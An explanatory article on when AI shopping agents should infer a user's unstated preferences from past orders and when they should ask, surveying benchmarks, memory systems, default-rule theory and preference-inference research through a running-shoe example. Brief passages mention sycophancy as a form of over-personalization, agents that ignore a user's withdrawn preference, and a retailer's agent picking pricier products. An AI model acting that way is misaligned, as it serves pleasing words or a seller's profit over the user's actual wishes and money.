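# When an AI agent should infer a user's unstated preferences from history and when it should ask

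## What a request leaves out and where the answer can be found

An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and carries out tasks by operating other software, such as searching a shop's catalogue, filling a basket and paying. People instruct agents in ordinary sentences, which leave things out. A user who types "Order me new running shoes" has given no size, width, brand, colour, price limit or delivery date. The request also leaves unclear who will wear the shoes, since "order me" can mean that the shoes are for the user or only that the user wants the agent to place the order. The agent has to settle all these details before it can buy anything. It can infer them from the user's past behaviour, ask, or do some of each, and researchers disagree about when it should use each approach.

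A *detail* is a choice the request leaves open. An *unstated preference* is anything the user wants but does not mention, including a preference the user forms only when asked. For example, a runner who has never thought about shoe width may remember, when asked about it, that their last pair pinched.

### Inferable and ask-only details

Suppose a user's account with a retailer holds ten past shoe orders, eight in size 42 and two in size 43. These orders are part of the user's *history*, the agent's record of their past behaviour: orders, returns, bookings, browsing and earlier conversations. A detail is *inferable* if the agent can recover its intended value from the history, and *ask-only* if the history does not settle it and only the user can supply the value. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces this distinction and builds a test of phone agents around it. It counts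 a detail as inferable only if the evidence is consistent, such as a dominant pattern in past events.

| Detail | Evidence the history might hold | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Eight orders in 42, two in 43 | Inferable, if the user will wear the shoes |
| Width | Fittings of past pairs, reasons for returns | Inferable where the retailer records them |
| Brand | Repeated orders of one make | Inferable if one make dominates |
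| Colour | Colours of past pairs | Inferable only if the user keeps to one |
| Price limit | Prices paid before | Ask-only for this month's budget, though past prices give a range |
| Delivery date | Usually nothing | Ask-only |
| Wearer | Nothing about this order | Ask-only |

The details depend on one another. If the shoes are for the user's brother, the eight orders in size 42 are no guide. The inference about size therefore depends on who the shoes are for, which the agent can learn only by asking and may never have noticed was missing. The two orders in size 43 may have been for someone else or for a make that runs small, or the user's feet may have changed. If they are the two latest orders, 43 could be the better guess. The chance that 42 is right for this order may therefore be higher or lower than the eight out of ten in the record.

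A detail can also change class when the agent gains access to another record. A shoe retailer's log doesn't show that the user has a race next Sunday, but an agent that can read the user's calendar could find the race and work out the latest useful delivery date.

### Why people leave details out

Stating a preference takes effort, and many preferences are too weak to justify it. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this choice mathematically. Each user shares the amount of information that minimizes the total of two losses, the effort of communicating and the mismatch between what the AI produces and what the user wanted. The user can also do the task alone for a fixed loss. The AI starts from the distribution of preferences in the whole population and updates on what the user tells it.

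In this model, people whose tastes are near the average say nothing and accept the AI's default output. People with less common tastes explain what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. The users who end up furthest from what they wanted are somewhere in the middle of this range, with tastes unusual enough that the average fits them badly but not so unusual that they opt out. So a runner who mildly prefers blue to grey is sensible not to mention colour, and will put up with grey.

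Castro and colleagues considered AI that generates content, such as text and images, and starts from an average over everyone. An agent with a user's history can start from that user's past orders instead, so a person with very wide feet doesn't have to mention them every time they order shoes. But the history also makes silence harder to interpret. A user who says nothing about size may not care, or may assume the agent has looked at the earlier orders.

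Some users leave out a detail because they do not yet know that it matters. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes long reports. When a researcher had reworded a question after reading an answer, they compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 cases, the last wording contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first wordings, 45% lacked a limit of scope such as a period or place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. These cases cannot be used to estimate how often requests in general are incomplete, because people seldom rewrite a question that worked the first time and three researchers are a very small sample.

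### How an agent reaches the history

A language model does not by itself keep a record of a user between sessions, so the software around it has to put the history in the prompt, the text that the model processes before it acts. If the history is only ten orders, the software can paste in the whole log. Longer records need *retrieval*, in which the software searches for the entries that resemble the request and adds only those. Many assistants also keep a *stored memory* of notes from earlier conversations, such as "runs on trails, dislikes white shoes".

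*Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent from Alibaba, the Chinese online retail group, that works in this way. One tool searches the user's past conversations and another opens a conversation in full. The agent first uses these to find preferences such as brand aversions and size history, asks the user to approve what it found, and then uses two more tools for the product catalogue. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), a test from the shopping platform Shopee, divides each shopper's requirements among the request, a stored profile that the agent has to open, and answers that it can get only by asking. This resembles the division between inferable and ask-only details, except that the profile states preferences explicitly. The agent only has to look them up, whereas it has to interpret behaviour such as ten shoe orders.

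*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), calls preferences that users state *explicit* and those an agent infers from their behaviour *implicit*. Explicit preferences are informative but sparse, so builders often rely on implicit ones.

Retrieval can leave out the orders that matter. If the search returns only five of the ten, all five may be in size 42, and the two that should have cast doubt on that size never enter the prompt. An agent can also retrieve a preference correctly and then misuse it. *Over-personalization* means applying a remembered preference where it does not belong, such as choosing the user's favourite colour for shoes meant for a colleague. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with memory, divides over-personalization into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy (telling users what pleases them). *Profiling* is any automated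 processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, so working out a shoe size from ten orders counts as profiling, whether or not the result is right.

### Preferences about the shoes and preferences about the help

A user can have preferences about the product, such as cushioned soles, and about how the agent should help, such as getting the user's approval before paying for anything over 100 euros. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey between *topical* preferences, which concern things and subjects, and *behavioural* preferences, which concern tone, reasoning style and manner of interaction. They note that behavioural preferences often stay stable across tasks, while topical ones vary more with context.

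Wishes about being consulted may be less stable, since someone who wants no questions about socks may want several about a flight. If they are equally stable, an agent could learn them once and apply them to groceries and flights as well as shoes. People also leave this preference unstated, and the ten shoe orders contain almost no evidence of it. An agent would have to check whether the user answered questions readily in earlier conversations or told it to get on with the job, or else ask how much they want to be consulted.

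### What changes when the agent buys

If a chatbot assumes the wrong shoe size while giving advice, the user can see the assumption on the screen and correct it with one more message. An agent that orders the wrong size has already spent the user's money, and the user may not find out until the parcel arrives days later. The user must then return the shoes and wait for another pair, which may not arrive until after the race.

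A mistake can also spread before the agent places the order, since an agent that filters the catalogue by size 42 will never see the pair in 43. Yu and colleagues call shopping "action-centric", in contrast to question answering, because the agent has to search a large catalogue, check attributes and revise its decisions as it goes. They traced the failures of an agent that ran on GPT-5 and found that it dealt with the user's preferences in its first few steps, then spent the rest of its time searching for products. A wrong preference at the start misdirected the later searches, and the agent rarely recovered.

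The *error cost* is what the user loses when the agent fills in a detail wrongly. It can vary widely within one order, since a runner can wear shoes in a dull colour but not shoes that are too small. The agent must weigh it against the *question cost*, which is the time, effort and annoyance of answering one question. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) presents a formal model of this trade-off, in which users dislike answering questions but their answers help the language model infer their preferences. The *value of information* is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns the answer before acting. It is zero when every possible answer would lead to the same purchase.

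Before a purchase, an agent can ask the user a *clarifying question* to settle an open detail ("Which size do you need?"). It can also ask for *confirmation* by showing the user a choice it has already filled in ("Size 42, arriving Thursday") and waiting for approval. If the agent does neither, a *default* takes effect, which is the value that applies when the user says nothing. Shops also set defaults, such as standard delivery, and an agent that overlooks the delivery date accepts the shop's default without deciding to.

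The better an agent's *calibration*, the more a user can leave it to decide whether to infer a preference or ask about it. Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Researchers seldom have enough real shoppers for such measurements, so many use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user in a test and answers the agent's questions.

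### From interface agents to agents that shop

The question is older than language models. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes e-mail and calendar assistants, built at the MIT Media Lab, that recorded what the user did in each situation and predicted the next action from the most similar past situations. The assistant suggested an action when its confidence passed a "tell-me" level, and acted without approval when it passed a higher "do-it" level. Users set both levels for each type of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. *Autonomous Interface Agents* (Lieberman, 1997) describes Letizia, a web-browsing assistant that inferred a user's interests from the pages the user opened and displayed other pages alongside them. Lieberman advised that such agents suggest rather than act, and thought they worked best where no single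 decision was critical. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presents LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that estimated from an e-mail how likely the reader was to want an appointment. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected value for the user.

The assumptions behind this early work fit shopping poorly. Maes and Kozierok expected their method to succeed only where users repeat themselves a lot, and a person who handles dozens of e-mails a day may take years to place ten shoe orders. Buying a pair of shoes is also more consequential than displaying a web page. AI companies are nevertheless introducing agents that buy on a consumer's behalf, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November. Some retail sites accept these agents, but others, including Amazon, block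 them, which also denies them the most direct route to the user's order log. According to LAist's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026), the National Retail Federation found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping that weekend. But Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reported that while 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

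There are five main positions on what an agent should do with a request like the one for running shoes. One is that it should fill in the details from the user's history and place the order. The opposite view is that it should ask, because only the user can say what they want this time. A middle position is that it should ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. A fourth is that it should guess but show its guess, such as size 42, so that the user can correct it. The fifth is that an agent should be limited in what it may infer from a person's history, even when its guesses are accurate.

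## The case for filling in details from the user's history

The case for inference starts with how often people repeat themselves. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing and how habitual it was. By the participants' own reports, habit had prompted 65% of the behaviours. People buy shoes less often than they make breakfast, so the figure does not carry over directly to shopping, but it suggests that past behaviour contains a good deal of information about the next choice. Some details also repeat for reasons other than habit. An adult's feet change slowly, so the runner will usually need the same shoe size from one order to the next.

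A person who delegates an errand also wants to be rid of the work. An agent that asks for the size, width, brand, colour, price and date hands much of that work back, needlessly if the answers are already in the user's account. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) describes a simulated user who had forgotten to buy dog food and told her agent to order some for home delivery. She didn't specify a brand, flavour, size or address, but her history contained all four: ZIWI, chicken, a 1 kg bag and a full street address. When only beef was in stock, she told the agent to decide, and it bought the beef, which she had already put in her basket for a later switch. The agent succeeded in all four trials. Lu and colleagues had instructed it not to ask for anything already in its memory, so the case shows this policy working under good conditions.

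Behaviour can also reveal preferences that people describe badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite research in which the order of questions changed what people reported about their values, and the last digits of a social security number changed what they would pay for goods. A runner asked to name a price limit may likewise be swayed by the last price they saw. Ten past orders show what the runner paid each time. Irrelevant numbers can influence purchases too, but the same number is unlikely to have influenced all ten.

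An agent can also infer preferences that a user might not think to state. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built software that reads a person's e-mails or screen and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score. From one participant's food-delivery e-mails, it inferred that they valued convenience and would pay for it. Eighteen people ran the software on their last 200 e-mails and judged 76% of the statements accurate, including every statement with the highest confidence score. Many of the statements were broad, such as that someone knew investments can lose money, and broad statements are easier to get right than specific details such as a shoe size.

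### From ten orders to a shoe size

An agent infers a detail by selecting relevant events in the user's history, giving older ones less weight, estimating the probability of each possible value, and choosing one. That value serves as a personalized default.

Selection means deciding which events are relevant to the detail. For the shoe size, the agent should count the runner's earlier running shoes, leave out pairs bought as gifts, and treat a pair returned as too large as evidence against its size. Clicks need more care than orders because they depend on what the shop displayed. A runner who clicked on three blue pairs may have seen no other colour. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes how search and recommendation researchers treat clicks and viewing time as noisy proxies and correct them for each item's position and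 presentation.

Discounting gives recent events more weight. The discount rate should depend on the detail, since a shoe size can stay the same for decades and a budget for only a month. Shaikh and colleagues had a language model set a separate rate for each statement, so that "is a PhD student" would fade more slowly than "is debugging a memory leak". Some of the system's errors still came from giving too much weight to a single recent purchase.

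The probability can come from a weighted count. Suppose that 42 and 43 are the only sizes in question, and that the agent adds one imaginary earlier order for each:

P(42) = (1 + total weight of orders in 42) / (2 + total weight of all orders)

If all ten orders have a weight of 1, this gives 9/12, or 0.75. The imaginary orders keep the agent from becoming certain on little evidence. After a single order in size 42, the formula gives 2/3, while a plain count would give 1.

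Now suppose that the two orders in 43 are the latest, and that an order's weight halves every five orders. The latest order has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.87, and so on down to 0.29 for the oldest. The two 43s together weigh 1.87 and the eight 42s weigh 3.92, so the probability of 42 is 4.92/7.79, or about 0.63. Other treatments of the same ten orders give other results:

| How the agent treats the ten orders | Calculation | Probability of 42 |
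|---|---|---|
| All count equally | 9/12 | 0.75 |
| The two 43s were gifts and drop out | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| Weight halves every five orders, 43s are the oldest | 6.18/7.79 | 0.79 |
| Weight halves every five orders, 43s are the latest | 4.92/7.79 | 0.63 |
| Weight halves every two orders, 43s are the latest | 2.60/5.31 | 0.49 |

With the fastest discount, the agent would guess 43. Ten orders from one person cannot show which discount is right, so a designer would have to estimate it from how often sizes change across many customers. Only measurements on real purchases can show whether the resulting probabilities are well calibrated.

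The most probable value is the natural choice when all errors are equally bad. With shoes, a pair that is too small may be worse than one that is too large, because a runner can wear a slightly large pair with thick socks but can do little with a pair that pinches. If the probability of size 42 is 0.63, the agent should order 43 when a pair that is too small would be more than about 1.7 times as bad for the user as one that is too large. At a probability of 0.75, it would have to be more than 3 times as bad.

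A language model can read the orders and state a size and its confidence in it, without doing the arithmetic. Shaikh and colleagues asked their model for a confidence score from 1 to 10, because the internal probabilities a model assigns to its words are often overconfident. They evaluated these scores with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Their full system scored 0.17. A version that could not search its earlier statements for relevant ones scored 0.36, worse than always answering 50%, although its statements were almost as accurate (73% against 76%). Access to the relevant history therefore improved the system's confidence estimates much more than the accuracy of its statements.

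### Memory built from behaviour

A shopping log is harder to interpret than notes from conversations, since it may show that someone looked at six pairs of shoes and bought one, but not why. *BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) builds a memory from such logs at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. It processes the log in batches, usually of about fifty product visits, and stores facts and claims. Ordinary code keeps the facts, which are a list of items from the latest three batches and running totals for categories, brands and product attributes that give less weight to older activity. A language model writes the claims, which concern the user's demographics, social relations, interests and current situation. Each claim has a confidence score from 1 to 5 and points to the visits that support it.

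The model reaches a claim about the user in stages, and each stage may use only the result of the previous one as evidence. If a user has looked at energy gels, long socks and a race belt, the model might first identify equipment for long runs as the common element, then marathon training as the theme, and finally conclude that the user is a regular distance runner. Working in stages makes it harder for the model to infer a user's personality from a single purchase.

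BehaviorMem revises its claims cautiously. It retires an interest only when new behaviour directly contradicts it, so a runner who buys no running gear all winter is still recorded as a runner. Claims about temporary needs can become dormant, which hides them from the agent until new evidence revives them. In demographic and social claims, a new value replaces an old one only if the new value has higher confidence. An old value with a confidence of 5 therefore stays in place, which could make an early, confident mistake hard to correct.

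Wang and colleagues tested BehaviorMem on 1,194 Taobao users, with logs from February 2023 to June 2026. After each batch, a language model read the memory and predicted which product categories would interest the user in the next batch, choosing from a list with three wrong categories for every right one. Random picks would find 25% of the right ones. In areas where the user often shopped, BehaviorMem found 61%, a simple ranking of categories by frequency and recency found 64%, and the raw recent history found 65%. In areas the user had rarely or never visited, BehaviorMem found 44%, the ranking 42%, and the raw history 43%. With a stronger model, the raw history still did best in familiar areas and matched BehaviorMem in unfamiliar ones.

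BehaviorMem beat the other memories written by language models, and it needed about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) where the raw history took over 7,000. But in familiar areas, removing the counted facts lowered the share of right answers from 61% to 53%, while removing the claims lowered it only to 60%. For a detail that repeats, such as a shoe size, a careful count may be all the agent needs. The test is a limited guide to what users want, because it counted as right whatever they went on to browse closely, save or buy, whether or not they were glad of it. Wang and colleagues also dropped refunds from the log without subtracting the refunded purchases, so a returned pair of shoes counted as much as a pair the user kept.

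HabitusMem, the system behind the dog-food order, reads conversations as well as behaviour logs. Its memory consists of short records, each with a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. For the runner, the claim might be that they wear size 42, the evidence eight orders, the scope their own running shoes, and the status "active". The status would change to "superseded" if the runner later moved to size 43, or to "retracted" if they asked the agent to stop using the information. Whenever the request or the history changes, a small language model rewrites the records from the raw log instead of reusing the old ones, and keeps only those that matter for the request.

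Lu and colleagues tested it on a set of delivery, dining and travel errands from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*. Chen and colleagues created 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, and scattered the evidence through conversations and logs of browsing, orders, reviews and searches. They mixed in irrelevant and misleading events, and changed some preferences between tasks. Lu and colleagues ran the errands with two agents and scored them from 0 to 1:

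| What the agent received | Agent on Qwen3.5-397B | Agent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Full history | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| HabitusMem records | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| A correct list of the user's preferences | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Access to the history roughly quadrupled the scores, which strongly supports using it. However, Chen and colleagues had planted the preferences in the histories, so the gain shows what inference can achieve when the history contains the answer. Agents also scored low when given a correct list of the user's preferences, so not knowing the preferences is not the only reason they fail. Lu and colleagues suggest that a general profile may lack the exact choices a particular transaction needs.

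Their results also show how much selection matters. The Qwen agent scored 0.34 using records written by an untrained version of the small model when that model could see the user's request, and 0.25 when it could not. The score fell to 0.19 when Lu and colleagues replaced the request with an unrelated question about history books. Training the small model did not change the Qwen agent's best score, but it raised the DeepSeek agent's from 0.29 to 0.36.

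An agent can fail to follow a user's preferences even when they are recorded correctly. In ten constructed cases where a user withdrew a preference, HabitusMem recorded every withdrawal, but one of the two agents respected the withdrawal in only one case and the other in two.

### One purchase, many explanations

Economists have long inferred wants from choices. Under the theory of *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s, someone who buys one pair of shoes when they could have afforded another shows that they prefer the first, if they choose rationally. Machine learning researchers use a similar method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, to infer a reward function from a person's behaviour. The function gives each outcome a numerical score for how much the person values it. Both methods need an assumption about how well people pursue what they want.

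Armstrong and Mindermann show how much depends on that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which covers everything that turns goals into actions, including biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function produces behaviour, p(R). An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function could produce it if paired with the right planner. The runner's eight orders in size 42 are consistent with a person who wants shoes that fit and chooses well. They are also consistent with a person who has no goal and accepts whatever size the website preselects, or one who wants shoes that hurt and always fails to get them.

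Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest account does not rule out the last two explanations, absurd as they seem, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. An absurd account can be very short because a program can build it directly from the behaviour, for instance by making the person's goal to do exactly what they did. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as with the runner who wants sore feet, adds almost nothing to the length. A realistic account has to describe human biases in detail and is probably longer. More observations do not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly. The observer needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour.

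Purchases don't always reflect preferences. The runner may have bought one brand eight times because it was always on sale, or taken a size 43 because the shop had run out of 42s. Habit can also lead people to do things they don't want to do. In the study by Rebar and colleagues, 76% of behaviours matched what the person intended, and the rest did not. An agent that reorders crisps every Friday for someone who is trying to give them up does the wrong thing, even though it predicted the behaviour correctly.

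Better psychological models can reduce the problem but will not remove it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of how wants lead to behaviour will be completely right. They cite experiments in which a wrong model produced large errors in the inferred goals, though the errors shrank as the model improved.

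### Why a shoe size needs weaker assumptions

But an agent buying shoes seldom needs to know the user's goals. All three explanations of the runner's orders predict that the next one will be in size 42. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns what an observer can conclude about goals, and it assumes the observer can already predict perfectly. Skalse and Abate likewise note that a system built to imitate someone doesn't need to work out their true intentions. They add that ambiguity and wrong models might be avoidable "in very narrow domains", and choosing among a few shoe sizes is a very narrow domain.

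To fill in size 42, the agent must not only predict what the runner would order but also assume that the earlier orders were mostly right, because copying a mistaken purchase repeats the mistake. This is a modest assumption for a size, since the runner wore the shoes and found out whether they fitted, and a bad fit often leads to a return or a different size next time. A discount could explain all eight purchases of one brand, but it is unlikely to explain the size, because few people choose a size because it is on sale.

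Broader inferences require stronger assumptions. To infer a favourite brand, the agent has to separate liking from price and availability, which it can do only if the log shows what other options the runner had. To infer how much the runner cares about saving money, it has to work out why they bought cheap shoes. They may be thrifty, may have been short of money at the time, or may believe that expensive shoes are no better, and each explanation could lead to a different purchase today. Xu and colleagues make a related distinction between data from before a task, which captures relatively stable characteristics, and data from the task itself, which reflects what the user intends at that moment. A shoe size is mostly stable, but a budget can change from month to month.

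Even for narrow details, imitating past choices works only while the situation stays similar. If the runner switches to a maker whose shoes run small, another size 42 will be too tight. The agent then has to infer the runner's foot length from the old size and convert it using the two makers' size charts. This requires the further assumption that the old shoes fitted, but still no theory of the runner's broader goals.

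## The case for asking the user

A user's history can't show what is new about the current request. When a runner asks an agent to order shoes, past orders may show what the runner bought for earlier races, but not that this pair is for the runner's brother, that a knee has started to hurt, or that money is short this month. Even an agent that converts perfectly between two brands' sizes can't learn these things from old orders. The user knows them and can type them in a few seconds.

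Asking also gets the user's authorization for the choice. If a runner ordering shoes tells the agent "42", the agent is following an instruction, and the choice is the runner's even if the shoes turn out to be too small. If the agent infers 42 from ten old orders, it has chosen for the runner, even if the inference was likely to be right. The difference matters when someone has to pay for a mistake, because the runner never agreed to the inferred size.

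Asking also gives people a chance to change their habits. Someone who is trying to give up crisps can say no when an agent asks whether to order them. An agent that guesses instead adds its own guesses to the history it relies on. If it orders a runner a ninth pair of shoes in size 42, and the runner puts up with a slightly tight fit, the agent will be more confident in that size next time.

### Sunstein's comparison of defaults and choices

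*Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) compares three ways of settling a detail, as does the law review article *Deciding by Default*. An *impersonal default*, such as standard delivery, gives everyone the same value unless they opt out. A *personalized default* gives each person a value based on their own past choices or those of similar people, as when an agent fills in size 42. *Active choosing* has no default, so nothing happens until the person decides.

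Defaults matter because people tend to keep them. Sunstein notes that about 12% of people consent to organ donation in Germany, where donors have to opt in, and 99.9% in Austria, where the law presumes consent. People put off the decision, take the default as a recommendation, or treat it as a starting point from which any change feels like a loss. Defaults have much less effect when people know what they want. When a British savings plan set an unusually high default contribution of 12% of pay, only about a quarter of employees still paid that rate a year later. Likewise, a runner who knows they need a size 43 shoe will correct an agent that proposes a 42, but if they have never thought about width, they will probably accept whatever width it proposes, so their silence is weak evidence that the width is right.

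| Approach | With the running shoes | When Sunstein favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal default | Everyone gets standard delivery | The choice is confusing and unfamiliar, people would rather not choose, and their needs are alike |
| Active choosing | The agent asks for the size and waits | Whoever would set an impersonal default knows too little, the choice is familiar, people want to choose, and their needs differ |
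| Personalized default | The agent fills in 42 from past orders | Needs differ, the default is accurate, whoever sets it is trustworthy, and people can opt out |

Sunstein thinks accurate personalized defaults offer almost all the advantages of asking people to choose, without the burden. He compares these defaults to spouses who order for each other in restaurants, though he notes in passing that people often misjudge what their family and friends like. The one advantage he reserves for asking is that people learn from making the choice themselves.

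But a buying agent may not meet the conditions. Sunstein assumes that opting out takes almost no effort, whereas a runner who receives the wrong shoes has to send them back. A retailer may also profit when its own agent chooses a more expensive pair, which makes the agent less trustworthy to set defaults. If the agent shows its guess before paying, the user can easily opt out, but the retailer may still profit from the more expensive pair.

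New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice*, a review of a book by Sunstein, disputes the point about learning. A clever default could include some variety, so people would meet new things without choosing them. This might work for breakfast cereal, where a disappointing box does little harm, but few runners would want an agent to experiment with their shoes just before a race.

In another paper, Sunstein argues that forcing people to choose when they would rather not is itself paternalistic. He proposes "simplified active choosing", which lets people take a default instead of answering. An agent could ask, "Which width do you need, or shall I decide?" In *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*, Sunstein (2017) bases the choice between defaults and questions on a form of cost-benefit analysis.

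### Asking few questions and keeping the answers

Every question takes some of the user's time, so an agent should ask only a few useful ones. It can find these by comparing the products it could buy. *ProductAgent*, a shopping system from 2025, condenses the matching products into statistics about their features and uses these to write its questions. If every suitable product is black, the agent has no reason to ask about colour. Questions are also easier to answer when they offer concrete options, such as "Thursday for free, or tomorrow for 8 euros?" instead of "What are your delivery requirements?"

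The order of the questions matters too. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., October 2025) tested how well language models uncover preferences through conversation. Its benchmark has three tasks, which are the game 20 Questions, requests for advice, and requests for summaries. In the advice task, a simulated user had a question and one to three hidden preferences. The assistant could ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and the user answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. After each turn the assistant drafted its advice, and a third model judged whether the draft satisfied every hidden preference.

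In their summary, Tsaknakis and colleagues report success rates from 32% to 98%, and the topic made a large difference. When users had three hidden preferences, the four assistants succeeded with 87% to 93% of those who wanted medical advice, but with only 17% to 50% of those who wanted help with shopping. Even with one hidden preference, they succeeded with only 53% to 73% of shoppers. This may be because a few standard questions, such as whether the user has any allergies, cover much of what matters in medicine, while a shopper may care about almost any feature of a product.

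These figures are rough because each topic had only ten users, the assistants were small models that are now well out of date, and the judge followed its instructions in only 74% of the conversations that other models checked. The test also required the assistant to ask a question every turn, but *PrefDisco* found in 2025 that models tend not to ask even when they can.

The transcripts show why an agent should ask broad questions first. One user who avoided spicy food was looking for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisines, then fine or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, so it learned of the preference on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about Indian regions, one region's dishes and local festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Likewise, a shoe-buying agent should ask whether anything about the last pair bothered the runner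 before it asks about the fabric of the upper.

The assistants' most common mistakes were contradicting a preference they had uncovered earlier in the conversation or applying it only in part. An agent therefore needs to store answers in a form it will use.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that asks users about their preferences and stores them as written rules. CLIPR starts with about ten example requests, each with several acceptable actions but no indication of which one the user prefers. A language model looks for differences between the actions that the conversation has not yet settled, such as temperature and sweetness for a drink with a sandwich. It asks about one difference at a time until it judges that it has enough information or reaches its limit, then turns the answers into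 rules such as "Always serve drinks cold."

CLIPR then applies the rules to new requests and tracks how often the user accepts the result. If accuracy drops unusually far below its past average, the model examines the failures and may ask another question. It adopts a revised rule only if that rule would do at least as well as the current one on the decisions made since the last change. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

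Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks. They invented one set of preferences for each, had a language model play the user, and averaged the results over four other models:

| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about preferences | 50% | 28% | 31% |
| Open questions, answers kept as a transcript | 64% | 34% | 60% |
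| Learning from corrections to each decision | 73% | 44% | 58% |
| CLIPR (questions, answers kept as rules) | 83% | 48% | 67% |

CLIPR also made up to 96% fewer language model calls than the method that learned from corrections. Rules written by one model often worked when another model applied them, which would let users take their preferences from one agent to another.

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried the three interactive methods on kitchen scenarios, with at most five opening questions. In scenarios similar to those the questions were based on, CLIPR chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 70% for the transcript method and 61% for learning from corrections. In less familiar scenarios, CLIPR scored 87% and the transcript method 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences.

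Asking five questions that serve for hundreds of errands burdens the user much less than asking five questions per errand. However, Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable. A rule saved last year is now part of the user's history, and the agent must still work out whether it applies today. For example, the agent should keep "I need wide shoes" for the next order, but not "I need them by Thursday."

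### When the user does not know the answer

The case for asking assumes that people can answer. Sunstein warns that active choosing can increase errors when a choice is technical and confusing, and Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin argue in *Beyond expert users* (2026) that shoppers often face such choices. Someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, cannot say what depth they want. Most tests of agents use a simulated user who can answer any question, so they reward agents for asking as many questions as possible.

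Saracay and colleagues propose a different model of the user, CoPref. Every user has a target item x\* with a set of features F, and prefers the value x\* has for each feature. At turn t, however, the user has formed preferences about only a subset S_t of those features. This subset starts small, whereas an expert's would equal F from the start, and it grows when the agent does something that helps. At the end, the user judges the agent's recommendations using only the features in the final subset.

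How an agent should elicit a preference depends on the type of feature. For a *search* feature, such as price or size, the agent only has to ask, because the user already has a preference. For an *experience* feature, it should show examples, because a runner may not know which style they like until they have seen a few pairs. For a *credence* feature, it should explain what the feature does. Few new runners could state a preference about heel-to-toe drop, the difference in height between a shoe's heel and its forefoot, until someone tells them what it affects.

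Saracay and colleagues adapted these types from economics, where the terms originally described whether a buyer can judge quality before purchase, after use, or perhaps never. The new meaning has a limit that is clear from the older one, since an agent can show the runner a photograph of a cushioned shoe but cannot let them feel it.

In a study to check the model, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. They differed in which option they chose for every feature except gender, so an agent cannot rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining. The study counted any stated preference as a success, without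 checking whether people would have been happier with the resulting sweater.

CoShop, the accompanying test, has 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues: H&M clothes, films and books. Each user is based on a real person, and the target is the last item this person bought or rated highly. The agent has up to five turns with the user, in which it can ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items. It then searches further and recommends five items, and succeeds if the user picks the target.

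The highest score any of the five models reached in any catalogue was 56%, by GPT-5.2 for clothes. GPT-4.1-mini had the best results for films (46%) and books (20%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the user's full preferences at the start but 27.6% when it had to talk with a CoPref user, so search ability was not the main obstacle. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could uncover every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. The models typically asked six to ten questions and explained nothing, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly.

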